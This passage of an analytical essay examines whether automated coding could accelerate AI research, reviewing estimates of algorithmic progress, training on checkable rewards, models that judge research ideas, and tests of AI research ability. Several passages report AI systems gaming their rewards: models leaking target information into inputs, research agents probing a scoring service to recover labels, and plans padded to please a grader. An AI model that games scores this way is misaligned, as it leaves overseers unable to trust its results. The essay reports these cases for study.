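In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses an example with invented numbers to show how to separate the gains from extra compute from the gains from better methods. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It plots how performance rose with compute under its 2025 methods, extends the curve, and finds that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model. The efficiency gain from better methods is therefore 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3. Combined with the threefold increase in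 compute, this is equivalent to having ten times as much compute as before.

Outsiders rarely see a company's own curves and have to estimate them from published results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and described each model's capability *C* as

*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

where *F* is the training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, since the models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in how much compute went into them. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

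The sixfold figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on *k*. Taken separately, the three families give about 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several other estimates that are no more certain, with error ranges that together run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess is about 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

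Such estimates treat any AI progress that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth in output that growth in inputs doesn't explain. The remainder includes new kinds of network, bug fixes, better training data and errors in the compute estimates, so a high rate of algorithmic progress isn't evidence of many new ideas.

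### Better methods against more compute

Even with these uncertainties, larger training runs alone do not easily explain recent progress. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better methods would have raised capabilities by about 0.3 units a year with no growth in compute. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so on that estimate methods account for slightly more than half of the improvement. Greenblatt, in *My picture of the present in AI*, guesses that their share is 60% or 80%.

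Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best available at the time.

Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because the compute used to train a model doesn't include the compute used in the experiments that led to its design. A company can use a lot of compute to find a better training method, then need less for the final run. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, the whole saving would count as an improvement in methods.

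### A few large changes or many small ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace gains in training efficiency to particular inventions. They started from an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They swapped out a small Transformer's modern components one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. For most components, the compute needed less than doubled.

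They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time. At small scale, all the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, gave a gain of 7.9 times, while multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. Ten small fixes of 20% each from a coding agent would multiply to a factor of 6.2 if they were independent, but real improvements overlap, so the total would probably be lower.

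Scale made the difference. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. In an extrapolation to the training runs of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360. The first two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

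This is the best evidence that progress came from a few big steps, but it depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the largest gains appear. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might have scaled better if researchers had tuned them for as many years as they tuned Transformers. The study also stops in 2023. An online reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many techniques in newer Chinese models that the study didn't test, such as ways to compress a model's working memory and keep very long training runs stable.

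Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a survey of fields such as chess and Go in which improvements were mostly incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over the years. A smooth curve doesn't rule out the big-step account, because a single invention can also produce one if its benefit grows with compute and compute grows steadily. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, even though the design never changes, but doesn't rise at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

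Better data is the strongest example of progress through patient work. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. Much of the data work was extracting more text from the web and filtering it better, for example with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

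Greenblatt told Patel and Han that automated researchers could test many such improvements by training models on differently filtered text and comparing the scores. An automated coder could do much of this without exceptional research judgment. But the results may not carry over to the largest models. Small models gain a lot from carefully chosen text because they have little spare capacity, while large ones can also use mediocre text. Most of the collections also drew on the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much better filtering can extract from it.

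Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models mattered little. They think it helped mainly by preventing the failures that appear as models and clusters grow, which made much larger training runs possible. Comparing small models doesn't capture that benefit. Gundlach and colleagues didn't vary the training data, so their method can't measure the effect of changes in it. The two studies therefore measure different parts of progress, and neither measures how much of the total came from rare ideas.

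### What held back four innovations

The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, comes closest to being a rare idea. It is a network that relates all the words in a passage to one another at once. Gundlach and colleagues found that it had a clear advantage in models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so showing that it worked didn't require much compute. Faster coding would have helped researchers test the idea, but not think of it.

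How much the Transformer contributed depends on what one counts. According to MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, an earlier analysis put its contribution at almost two years' worth of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues' much larger estimate includes the added benefit from later growth in compute. They estimate that the Transformer was worth a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 and 352 at the scale of 2023. The increase came from engineering, chip purchases and the years of tuning that made such large runs work.

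Compute-optimal training, by contrast, involved no new kind of network. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and other researchers recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Two years later a DeepMind team found that model and data should grow in equal proportion, which became known as the Chinchilla rule after the team's model. Later researchers traced the 2020 mistake to experiments that were too small, an incomplete count of parameters and a badly chosen training setting.

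The two rules perform about equally well within the range that the 2020 study tested, and the older rule does worse only in larger models. The scarce resources were therefore a well-designed experiment and enough compute to extend it. Coding agents could have run the tests, but somebody first had to doubt an accepted rule and decide that checking it was worth the money. The estimated gain of 3.7 assumes that developers had been following the old rule, which is uncertain.

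With mixture-of-experts models, the engineering seems to have been harder than the idea. These models save compute by using only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts, for each piece of text. The basic idea dates from the early 1990s. To make it work in a large language model, developers have to spread the text evenly, or some experts will be overloaded while others go unused. The online reply to Gundlach and colleagues says that DeepSeek-V3 chooses 8 of 256 specialised experts for each piece of text and also uses one shared expert for all text. Better balancing let its developers stop discarding text that exceeded an expert's capacity. Agents that can write and debug code quickly are well suited to this kind of problem. Gundlach and colleagues take the gain from mixture-of-experts to be about twofold, a figure from other studies that they did not test.

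Reinforcement learning for reasoning depended more on earlier investments in compute. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, which suggests how much of the improvement came after pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

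| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text considerably better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. In these comparisons, a new training method raised scores more than a substantial improvement in pretraining did.

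That method would probably have failed a few years earlier, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward when a model never succeeds. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2, even though somebody could have had the idea then. The compute used to train stronger models made the idea useful. Once OpenAI had shown that the method worked, DeepSeek came close to o1 within months and with less training compute, possibly with help from the outputs of stronger models. Neither the engineering nor a shortage of chips delayed DeepSeek for long, and knowing which method would work was a great advantage.

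OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods mostly harness the intelligence a model gains in pretraining, when it learns to predict a very large body of data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed test set has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times faster than before. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki thinks another "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That suggests new ideas contributed to the recent fall, but larger training runs and better data would also lower the loss, and the curve alone doesn't show which of these caused it.

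Many improvements made after pretraining need only ordinary ideas. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson said that a single improvement in prompting, fine-tuning or the software around a model could often raise performance in some area as much as using five times more training compute would, and sometimes as much as twenty times more. Researchers came up with many of these tricks without running large experiments. Automated coders that are even moderately inventive should find plenty of them.

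### Ideas that work only at large scale

Inventions whose benefit grows with compute might be less valuable to automated researchers than they were to past researchers, because automation would multiply research labour much faster than companies can build data centres. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. In that case, automating AI R&D could greatly improve algorithms but bring little immediate gain in capabilities.

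Davidson thinks the real effect is much smaller, because companies probably measure their gains over months rather than decades. In the example above, the 2026 methods looked 3.3 times as efficient when the company compared them at the larger 2026 scale. Davidson corrects for this by training with the new methods on only the 10²⁵ operations used in 2025. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the result, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 scale, so most of the 3.3-fold gain doesn't depend on extra compute. The Transformer's advantage grew far more because compute grew enormously between 2017 and 2023.

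Davidson's comparison is more relevant for a gap of a year or two, but the numbers are invented, and Davidson is guessing at how companies measure efficiency. On the other hand, a company that already trains very large models would get the full benefit of a scale-dependent invention immediately, whereas the Transformer's took years to arrive. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that such algorithms can support arguments for or against runaway progress, depending on one's other assumptions.

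Finding an invention is a separate problem from exploiting it. Small tests can miss methods that work only in large models, such as training on human feedback, and Gundlach and colleagues note that some of these methods might even make small models worse. The opposite mistake is also common, and Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

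An automated coder could produce thousands of promising small results. Finding out which ones hold at large scale takes either many large runs or someone who can predict the results of large runs from small ones, and automated coding provides neither.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Compute and methods improved together, so few comparisons separate their effects. Nobody trained a leading LSTM with the compute of 2023, and outsiders don't know how good GPT-4 would have been with ten times the compute and the same methods. The Transformer's success also attracted engineers who improved it, so comparing it with a design that most researchers abandoned partly measures the effect of that extra engineering.

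Some apparent improvements in methods come from compute used to train other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. The usual accounting counts this as a large efficiency gain and leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Companies that train models on synthetic text from their own best models create the same problem on a larger scale.

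Even the timing of an acceleration is uncertain evidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but OpenAI released the first reasoning models five months after that date. When Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on artificial data, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time when there was none.

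A single new model is harder still to interpret. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations for a jump in the abilities of Anthropic's models in 2026. Anthropic may have been catching up after a weak period or used an unusually large amount of compute, reinforcement learning may have begun to teach more general skills, or AI may have made the researchers more productive. Todd doubts the last explanation, but each would produce a similar jump in the scores. METR found that even much of the internal evidence Anthropic showed it in confidence had several plausible interpretations.

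Public competitions offer a more complete history. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach studied the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as they can. Each record is documented. But 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* notes that failed attempts are not, and that a model with 124 million parameters may be a poor guide to one with more than 100 billion. Without the failures, one can't tell whether a winning change was a good guess or was found by trying hundreds of changes that didn't work. A good guess would be evidence of research judgment, while coding agents can already attempt trial and error on that scale.

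AI companies could settle part of the question by publishing how their newest methods perform with the previous year's compute, as Davidson asks them to do. This would show how much of each gain depends on larger training runs. Outsiders would also need the companies' records of abandoned experiments to learn how much judgment went into finding those methods.

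## Whether training on checkable tasks teaches research judgment

Coding models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's work. If this training also builds research judgment, an automated coder should already have a good deal of it, and the automation of AI research could follow soon after that of coding. If not, companies that want AI to supply this judgment need another way to train it, and several research groups have been trying to find one.

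### How a coding model learns from tests

Suppose the task is to repair a function so that it passes 20 tests. The model writes eight different repairs, and a program runs the tests on each. A repair that passes every test earns a reward of 1, and any other repair earns 0. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

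If two of the eight repairs pass, the group average is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training changes the model's parameters to make attempts like the successes more likely and attempts like the failures less likely, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The cycle then repeats with another task. If all eight repairs pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

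The same method works wherever a program can check whether an answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, formal logic, games and questions with answers in a database. A fixed checker is also harder to fool than a second model that has learned to imitate human ratings. But a wrong solution can still pass, for example if a model writes code that handles only the 20 test cases.

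### Why research decisions are hard to score

Research results arrive much later than software test results and depend partly on luck. Suppose one training method is better than another, but only by half as much as results typically vary between identical runs. In a single comparison, the worse method would win about 36% of the time, and an AI trained on the outcome would be rewarded for choosing it. Picking the better method 95% of the time would take about 22 runs of each.

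Those runs also require far more computation than software tests. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model propose changes to the training of a small language model, with 124 million parameters, and rewarded it according to the results. Each trial took 25 minutes on eight chips, and each update of the model required 128 trials. For this one problem, 68 updates took about 8,700 ideas and up to 29,000 chip-hours.

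GRPO also needs several attempts at the same task to compare. A company that chooses between two research programmes usually pursues one and never learns what the other would have achieved. Published papers similarly contain little about the ideas their authors dropped.

Some research decisions are easier to score. Testing a choice between two settings in a small experiment is quick and takes fairly little compute, so a model could learn that kind of judgment in much the same way as it learns to code.

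### How the skill might carry over

Practice on checkable tasks may build general habits, such as planning ahead, noticing mistakes and abandoning an approach that isn't working. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites some evidence of this. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is very good at creative writing, although most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning tasks. In another study, reinforcement learning on mathematics improved a model in many other fields, while fine-tuning it on mathematical examples helped much less in those fields.

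*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested whether training on one kind of task improves performance on another, varying the tasks and the type of reward separately. Training on ordinary chat requests with a learned reward model improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics with a checker did. With a checker, however, performance on open-ended tasks levelled off whatever the training tasks were, and further gains required a reward model. These results count against the idea that checkers alone will teach open-ended skills, but they provide little evidence about agents that work for days, because the experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters that gave single answers without extended reasoning.

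Models can also practise on small research problems whose solutions can be scored. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes a way to generate such problems automatically. Each comes with a dataset, starter code and a program that scores solutions, and an agent can edit, run and resubmit its work within a fixed number of steps. An agent trained on thousands of these problems would try ideas and see the results far more often than a human researcher does. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* suggests that companies could teach skills such as spotting suspicious code or odd data by generating many labelled examples, or by training models to imitate what their own researchers type.

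Better pretraining may make judgment easier to teach. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models on the same 6,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair had worked better. Training raised the accuracy of the older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 45% to 54%, and that of GPT-4.1 from 52% to 77%. Wen and colleagues suspect GPT-4.1 benefited from stronger reasoning and more recent knowledge of the field.

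The main drawback of scored practice is that it covers only what somebody can score. In *Scientist World*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) turned 1,000 AI papers into environments in which an agent tries to improve on the paper's method. They chose these from almost 125,000 papers, excluding any that were mainly about theory, a benchmark, a dataset or a single finding, and favouring those with cheap experiments. Because each environment specifies what the agent has to improve, an agent could learn a lot about improving methods but would get no practice at recognizing when researchers are measuring the wrong thing.

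Models also find ways to raise the score without solving the problem. While Si and colleagues were developing their system, models repeatedly changed the small language model so that its input leaked information about the words it had to predict. A good researcher would treat the resulting jump in performance as a bug, but rewarding a model for the jump teaches it to look for more such bugs.

### Training models to predict which ideas succeed

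Wen and colleagues used published experiments instead of running new ones. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and trained GPT-4.1 to predict which method did better. The full system could also search earlier papers. On 45 pairs from language research, the system was right 29 times, compared with 22 for a majority vote of five experts. The best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have been right 27 times. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system was right 21 times. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

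The model did best when it was trained only on which idea had won. When Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning first, it scored 48%, no better than before training. A model that can pick winners but not explain why they won could still rank ideas, but it would be less useful for working out what to try after a failure.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) did get a model to reason before answering. They trained models with about 8 billion parameters on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards in language research. The version that did best on unfamiliar fields often gave empty reasons, such as calling one idea "more recent" when neither description had a date. Another version stopped giving reasons partway through training. When Mule and colleagues penalised short answers,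 it repeated the same three or four sentences before giving its prediction. The reward depended on the prediction and the format, so it gave the models no incentive to reason well.

### Training on citations and peer review

Citations offer far more data than experiments do. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, collected about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, and trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. They used one of these models to provide the reward for training another model to propose follow-up research. Three leading language models preferred the ideas this second model produced after training to those it produced before 81.5% of the time.

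Much of that improvement had little to do with citations. When Tong and colleagues used an *untrained* judge to provide the rewards, the resulting model still won 73% of its comparisons. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the win rates show only which ones other language models rated as more promising.

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave their judge a research goal along with each idea, so that it couldn't score well just by recognising a popular topic. The judge sorted ideas into five citation levels with 48% accuracy, compared with 28% for GPT-5. A model trained with rewards from this judge produced ideas that automatic judges rated as impactful 52% of the time, up from 31%. The training and test papers came from the same years, so the results don't show whether the judge could predict what researchers would value later.

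The table shows how trained judges performed on later papers and in other fields, with results on familiar material for comparison. All three studies counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right item in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Study | Test material | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Later papers | 52% | 77% |
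| Mule and colleagues | Same field and period | 25% | 71% |
| Mule and colleagues | Other fields, 2024 onwards | 13% | 49% |
| Tong and colleagues | Same fields and period | 70% | 83% |
| Tong and colleagues | Papers from 2025 | 72% | 83% |
| Tong and colleagues, trained only on computer science | Physics | 64% | 71% |

Accuracy held up well over time but less well across fields. The version of Mule and colleagues' model shown here beat GPT-5 by ten percentage points in language research, but by only three in other fields. AI R&D may not require much transfer between fields, since a company could train on its own experiments. But it keeps producing new kinds of method, and old results may not predict well how those will perform.

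The citation-trained judge did less well in an outside check. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on recent papers reduced to a research question, a motivation, a method and an experimental plan. The judge picked the more cited of two papers 60.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was right only 51.6% of the time when telling accepted conference submissions from rejected ones, whereas Tong and colleagues had reported up to 88.5% on a similar test using review scores. One likely reason for the difference is that abstracts often include results, so a judge that reads them doesn't have to predict whether the idea will work.

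Xin and colleagues trained their own judge on a mixture of reviews, citations and artificial examples, all from before the test period. It was right 67.8% of the time on reviews and 72.4% on citations. When it chose the best of seven AI-generated ideas, human experts preferred its choice to GPT-5.5's in 63% of the cases where they had a preference, though this could be due to chance. It therefore seems possible to train a model to judge ideas before they are tested, but if the model is wrong about three times in ten, many bad ideas would still take up computing time.

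These judges may also learn the wrong thing. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) objects that citations measure authors' visibility and journals' prestige more than the quality of research. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) instead trains models on which journal accepted a paper. That avoids waiting for citations, but it teaches editors' preferences and has so far covered only the social sciences. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well models anticipate what researchers go on to study, and warns that a good match isn't proof of merit. An AI that learned a field's preferences perfectly would also learn its blind spots, and might dismiss an unfashionable idea that later proves important.

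### Training on research plans

Another approach is to reward a model for planning research well, without waiting to see how the research turns out. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract a research goal from each of about 6,900 machine-learning papers, along with a checklist of ten things a good plan should include. A second model proposed plans, and a frozen copy of that model graded them. Only the grader was given the checklist, which made grading easier than planning.

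Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans the model wrote before and after training. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and when all three experts assigned to a goal agreed, they chose the trained model's plan in 31 of 33 cases. The experts found the trained model's experiments more thorough but its plans harder to carry out.

The improvement carried over to other fields. A model trained only on medical papers scored 15% higher than the original on machine-learning goals, as graded by other language models. But training for too long was harmful. After about 120 steps, scores from the frozen grader kept rising while scores from a stronger outside grader stopped rising, apparently because the plans were filling up with unnecessary detail.

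This is probably the best evidence that training can improve experimental design. It is weaker evidence that training can teach a model to choose research directions, because the goals came from papers that conferences had already accepted. Nobody ran the experiments, so a plan could satisfy the checklist and still fail.

### Rewards from executed experiments

Ideas can be scored without a judge by running the proposed experiments. Si and colleagues tried this on training a small language model faster and on improving how a model learns mathematics. On the mathematics problem, 40 updates raised the average result of the proposed ideas from 25% to 34%, still below the 48% scored by the method the model was trying to improve. Ideas that failed to run counted as zero, so part of the gain may have come from proposing simpler changes. The best result in each batch showed no clear upward trend.

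On the language-model problem, 51 of the first 128 ideas were versions of two simple tricks, rising to 119 of 128 by the end of training. The model also spent less time thinking, probably because ideas that took more thought were harder to implement and crashed more often.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) explains why this happens. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one exceptional result. Suppose a safe idea always improves a model by 2%, while a risky one improves it by 50% one time in a hundred and otherwise does nothing. The risky idea has an average gain of 0.5%, so training favours the safe one, even though a company that can afford a few hundred small runs would much prefer the risky one. Rewarding the best result in a batch would reduce this problem, but luck would then have more influence on what the model learns.

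Lu and colleagues had more success by training on many different problems, where Si and colleagues had trained on one at a time. They rewarded a small model for ideas that worked when a separate, stronger model carried them out. On the median problem not seen in training, the small model's ideas did as well as those of leading models. The variety may have helped because no single trick works on every problem. This is the most direct evidence so far that training on short research loops improves a model's ideas on new problems. But all the problems had a fixed score, and most took little compute to run, so it is unclear whether the same training would help a model decide which large experiment a company should use its chips for.

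Companies also have records of past experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) found that giving a model such records helped it predict the results of new experiments, sometimes in settings that the records didn't cover. Records of experiments that brought no improvement are worth keeping too. So far the benefit has come from putting the records in the model's prompt, and training on them is the obvious next step.

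### What AI's mathematical discoveries show

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that AI can have new ideas when a reliable checker exists. For some problems, the checker can score every attempt. *CURIO* (2026) trains models on tasks such as arranging 26 circles to maximize the sum of their radii. The model writes a program that produces an arrangement, and a scorer measures the result, giving zero if it is invalid.

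AI had much less guidance along the way on the famous problems it solved in 2026. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed a day later, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

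A long proof requires many decisions about which approach to pursue and when to give up on it. A checker can confirm that each completed step is valid, but not that it helps complete the proof. These results therefore weaken the claim that AI can only do routine work or recombine familiar methods. They also suggest that a model can make good choices over a long project when only the final result has a clear test, which is one of the abilities AI research requires.

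Other parts of AI research have no equivalent in these problems. Mathematicians had already decided that the conjectures were important, so the AI didn't need to. A correct proof also stays correct, while a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Human work also supplied some of the foundations. OpenAI's models proved in October that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The outside experts who accepted the proof wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the proof relied on earlier human work without properly crediting it.

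If the skill extends to AI research, it should appear first in problems that most resemble mathematics, such as making chip code faster or reaching a given performance with less compute. Choosing which problems to work on would be a harder test. A proof checker accepts any correct proof, whether of a trivial theorem or a famous conjecture, so training on its results can't teach a model which of them is worth proving.

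## What tests of AI research judgment have found

Tests of AI research ability differ in how much the AI has to decide. In the most restricted tests, people supply the problem, the starting code and a scoring method, and the AI only has to find changes that raise the score. In the most open ones, the AI also has to choose what to study and interpret the results. An automated coder could do well on the restricted tests with little research judgment, so the open ones are better evidence about the gap between automating coding and automating research.

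### A fixed goal and a fixed score

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, and the new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

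Because speedups multiply, doublings are a fairer way to compare them. The human achieves 2 doublings, Opus 4 about 1.6 and Mythos Preview about 5.7. Anthropic doesn't say how far a person would get in a week. It also warns that the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so real training runs would not go 52 times faster. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* adds that Anthropic's internal test uses ordinary processors, whereas companies train large models on specialised chips.

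Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a larger experiment on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun in which the AI tries to improve the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters. Eighteen models made a total of 153 attempts. Each attempt used eight H200 chips, and some lasted eight days. Each model needs several attempts because one lucky run can make a weak model look inventive. Prime Intellect isn't convinced that methods found this way would help to train large models.

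Karpathy's "autoresearch" project of March 2026 uses the same loop of changing code, running it and checking a score. Owen and Bye cite it as evidence that AI can already optimize a metric somebody else has defined. The agent improved Karpathy's training setup overnight, but it only had to beat his own tuning. AI has also become good at reproducing finished research. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can rerun a published paper's code and get the same results, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

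METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people spent eight hours of active work making a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. This figure compares working time, not the speed of the scripts. Because both groups had AI, it measures the improvement between two models and not the full benefit of using AI.

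On all these tasks, a bad guess usually wastes little time, because the AI soon finds out that a change didn't help. It can make up for poor judgment by trying more changes.

### A given problem and a free choice of method

In Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Anthropic's agents had to come up with their own methods. The problem comes from AI safety: if AI becomes smarter than people, how can people still supervise its training? In the experiment, a small language model played the part of the human supervisor and a model eight times larger played the part of the smarter AI. The small model labelled examples, such as which of two chat replies was better, and made many mistakes. The task was to train the larger model on these flawed labels so that it did as well as it would have with correct ones. The score was

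share of gap recovered = (result − small model's result) / (larger model's result with correct labels − small model's result)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the larger one would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. A score of 0.23 then means 64.6% accuracy, and a score of 0.97 means 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days, reached 0.97. The copies proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings on a forum. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

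The agents had advantages in this comparison. The two researchers spent their week tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new methods and build on the researchers' versions of the old ones. The agents also worked several times as many hours. Still, some of the agents' successful methods came from directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

Besides supplying the problem and the score, Wen and colleagues gave each agent on one team a different, loosely worded research direction. That team improved much faster and finished with a higher score than a team without such guidance, whose agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own predictions. The agents did even worse when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded sensible didn't work. They did best when they could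 test a hypothesis with a small experiment before committing to it.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers to the scoring service without limit, so they could work out a correct label by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, which let them ignore the small model's labels. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on kinds of data the agents hadn't used to develop them. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding, but the other worked only on mathematics.

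Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems. The gain was half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model to express its preferences. One failed attempt doesn't show that the agents' ideas are useless at scale, but the study didn't produce an idea that works there, which is what a company needs.

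A follow-up in August had more success with transfer. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude trained models to do better on public tests of misbehaviour such as deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. Anthropic (2026) reports that the best method against deception also worked in a separate audit of long conversations, and on a model 4.5 times larger. That model had only 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on the largest models. When carried out, the AI's best ideas also produced better results than the average idea from experienced researchers, but the best of several attempts will usually beat an average even when the two sides are equally good.

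In Owen and Bye's InnovationEval, AI agents had a similar amount of freedom but produced much less impressive results. They had to invent a method for post-training, the training that follows pretraining, that beat a strong existing method. Owen and Bye compared the agents' results with those of a method humans had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents hadn't seen this method.

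| | Weak-to-strong study | InnovationEval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Nine copies of Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 |
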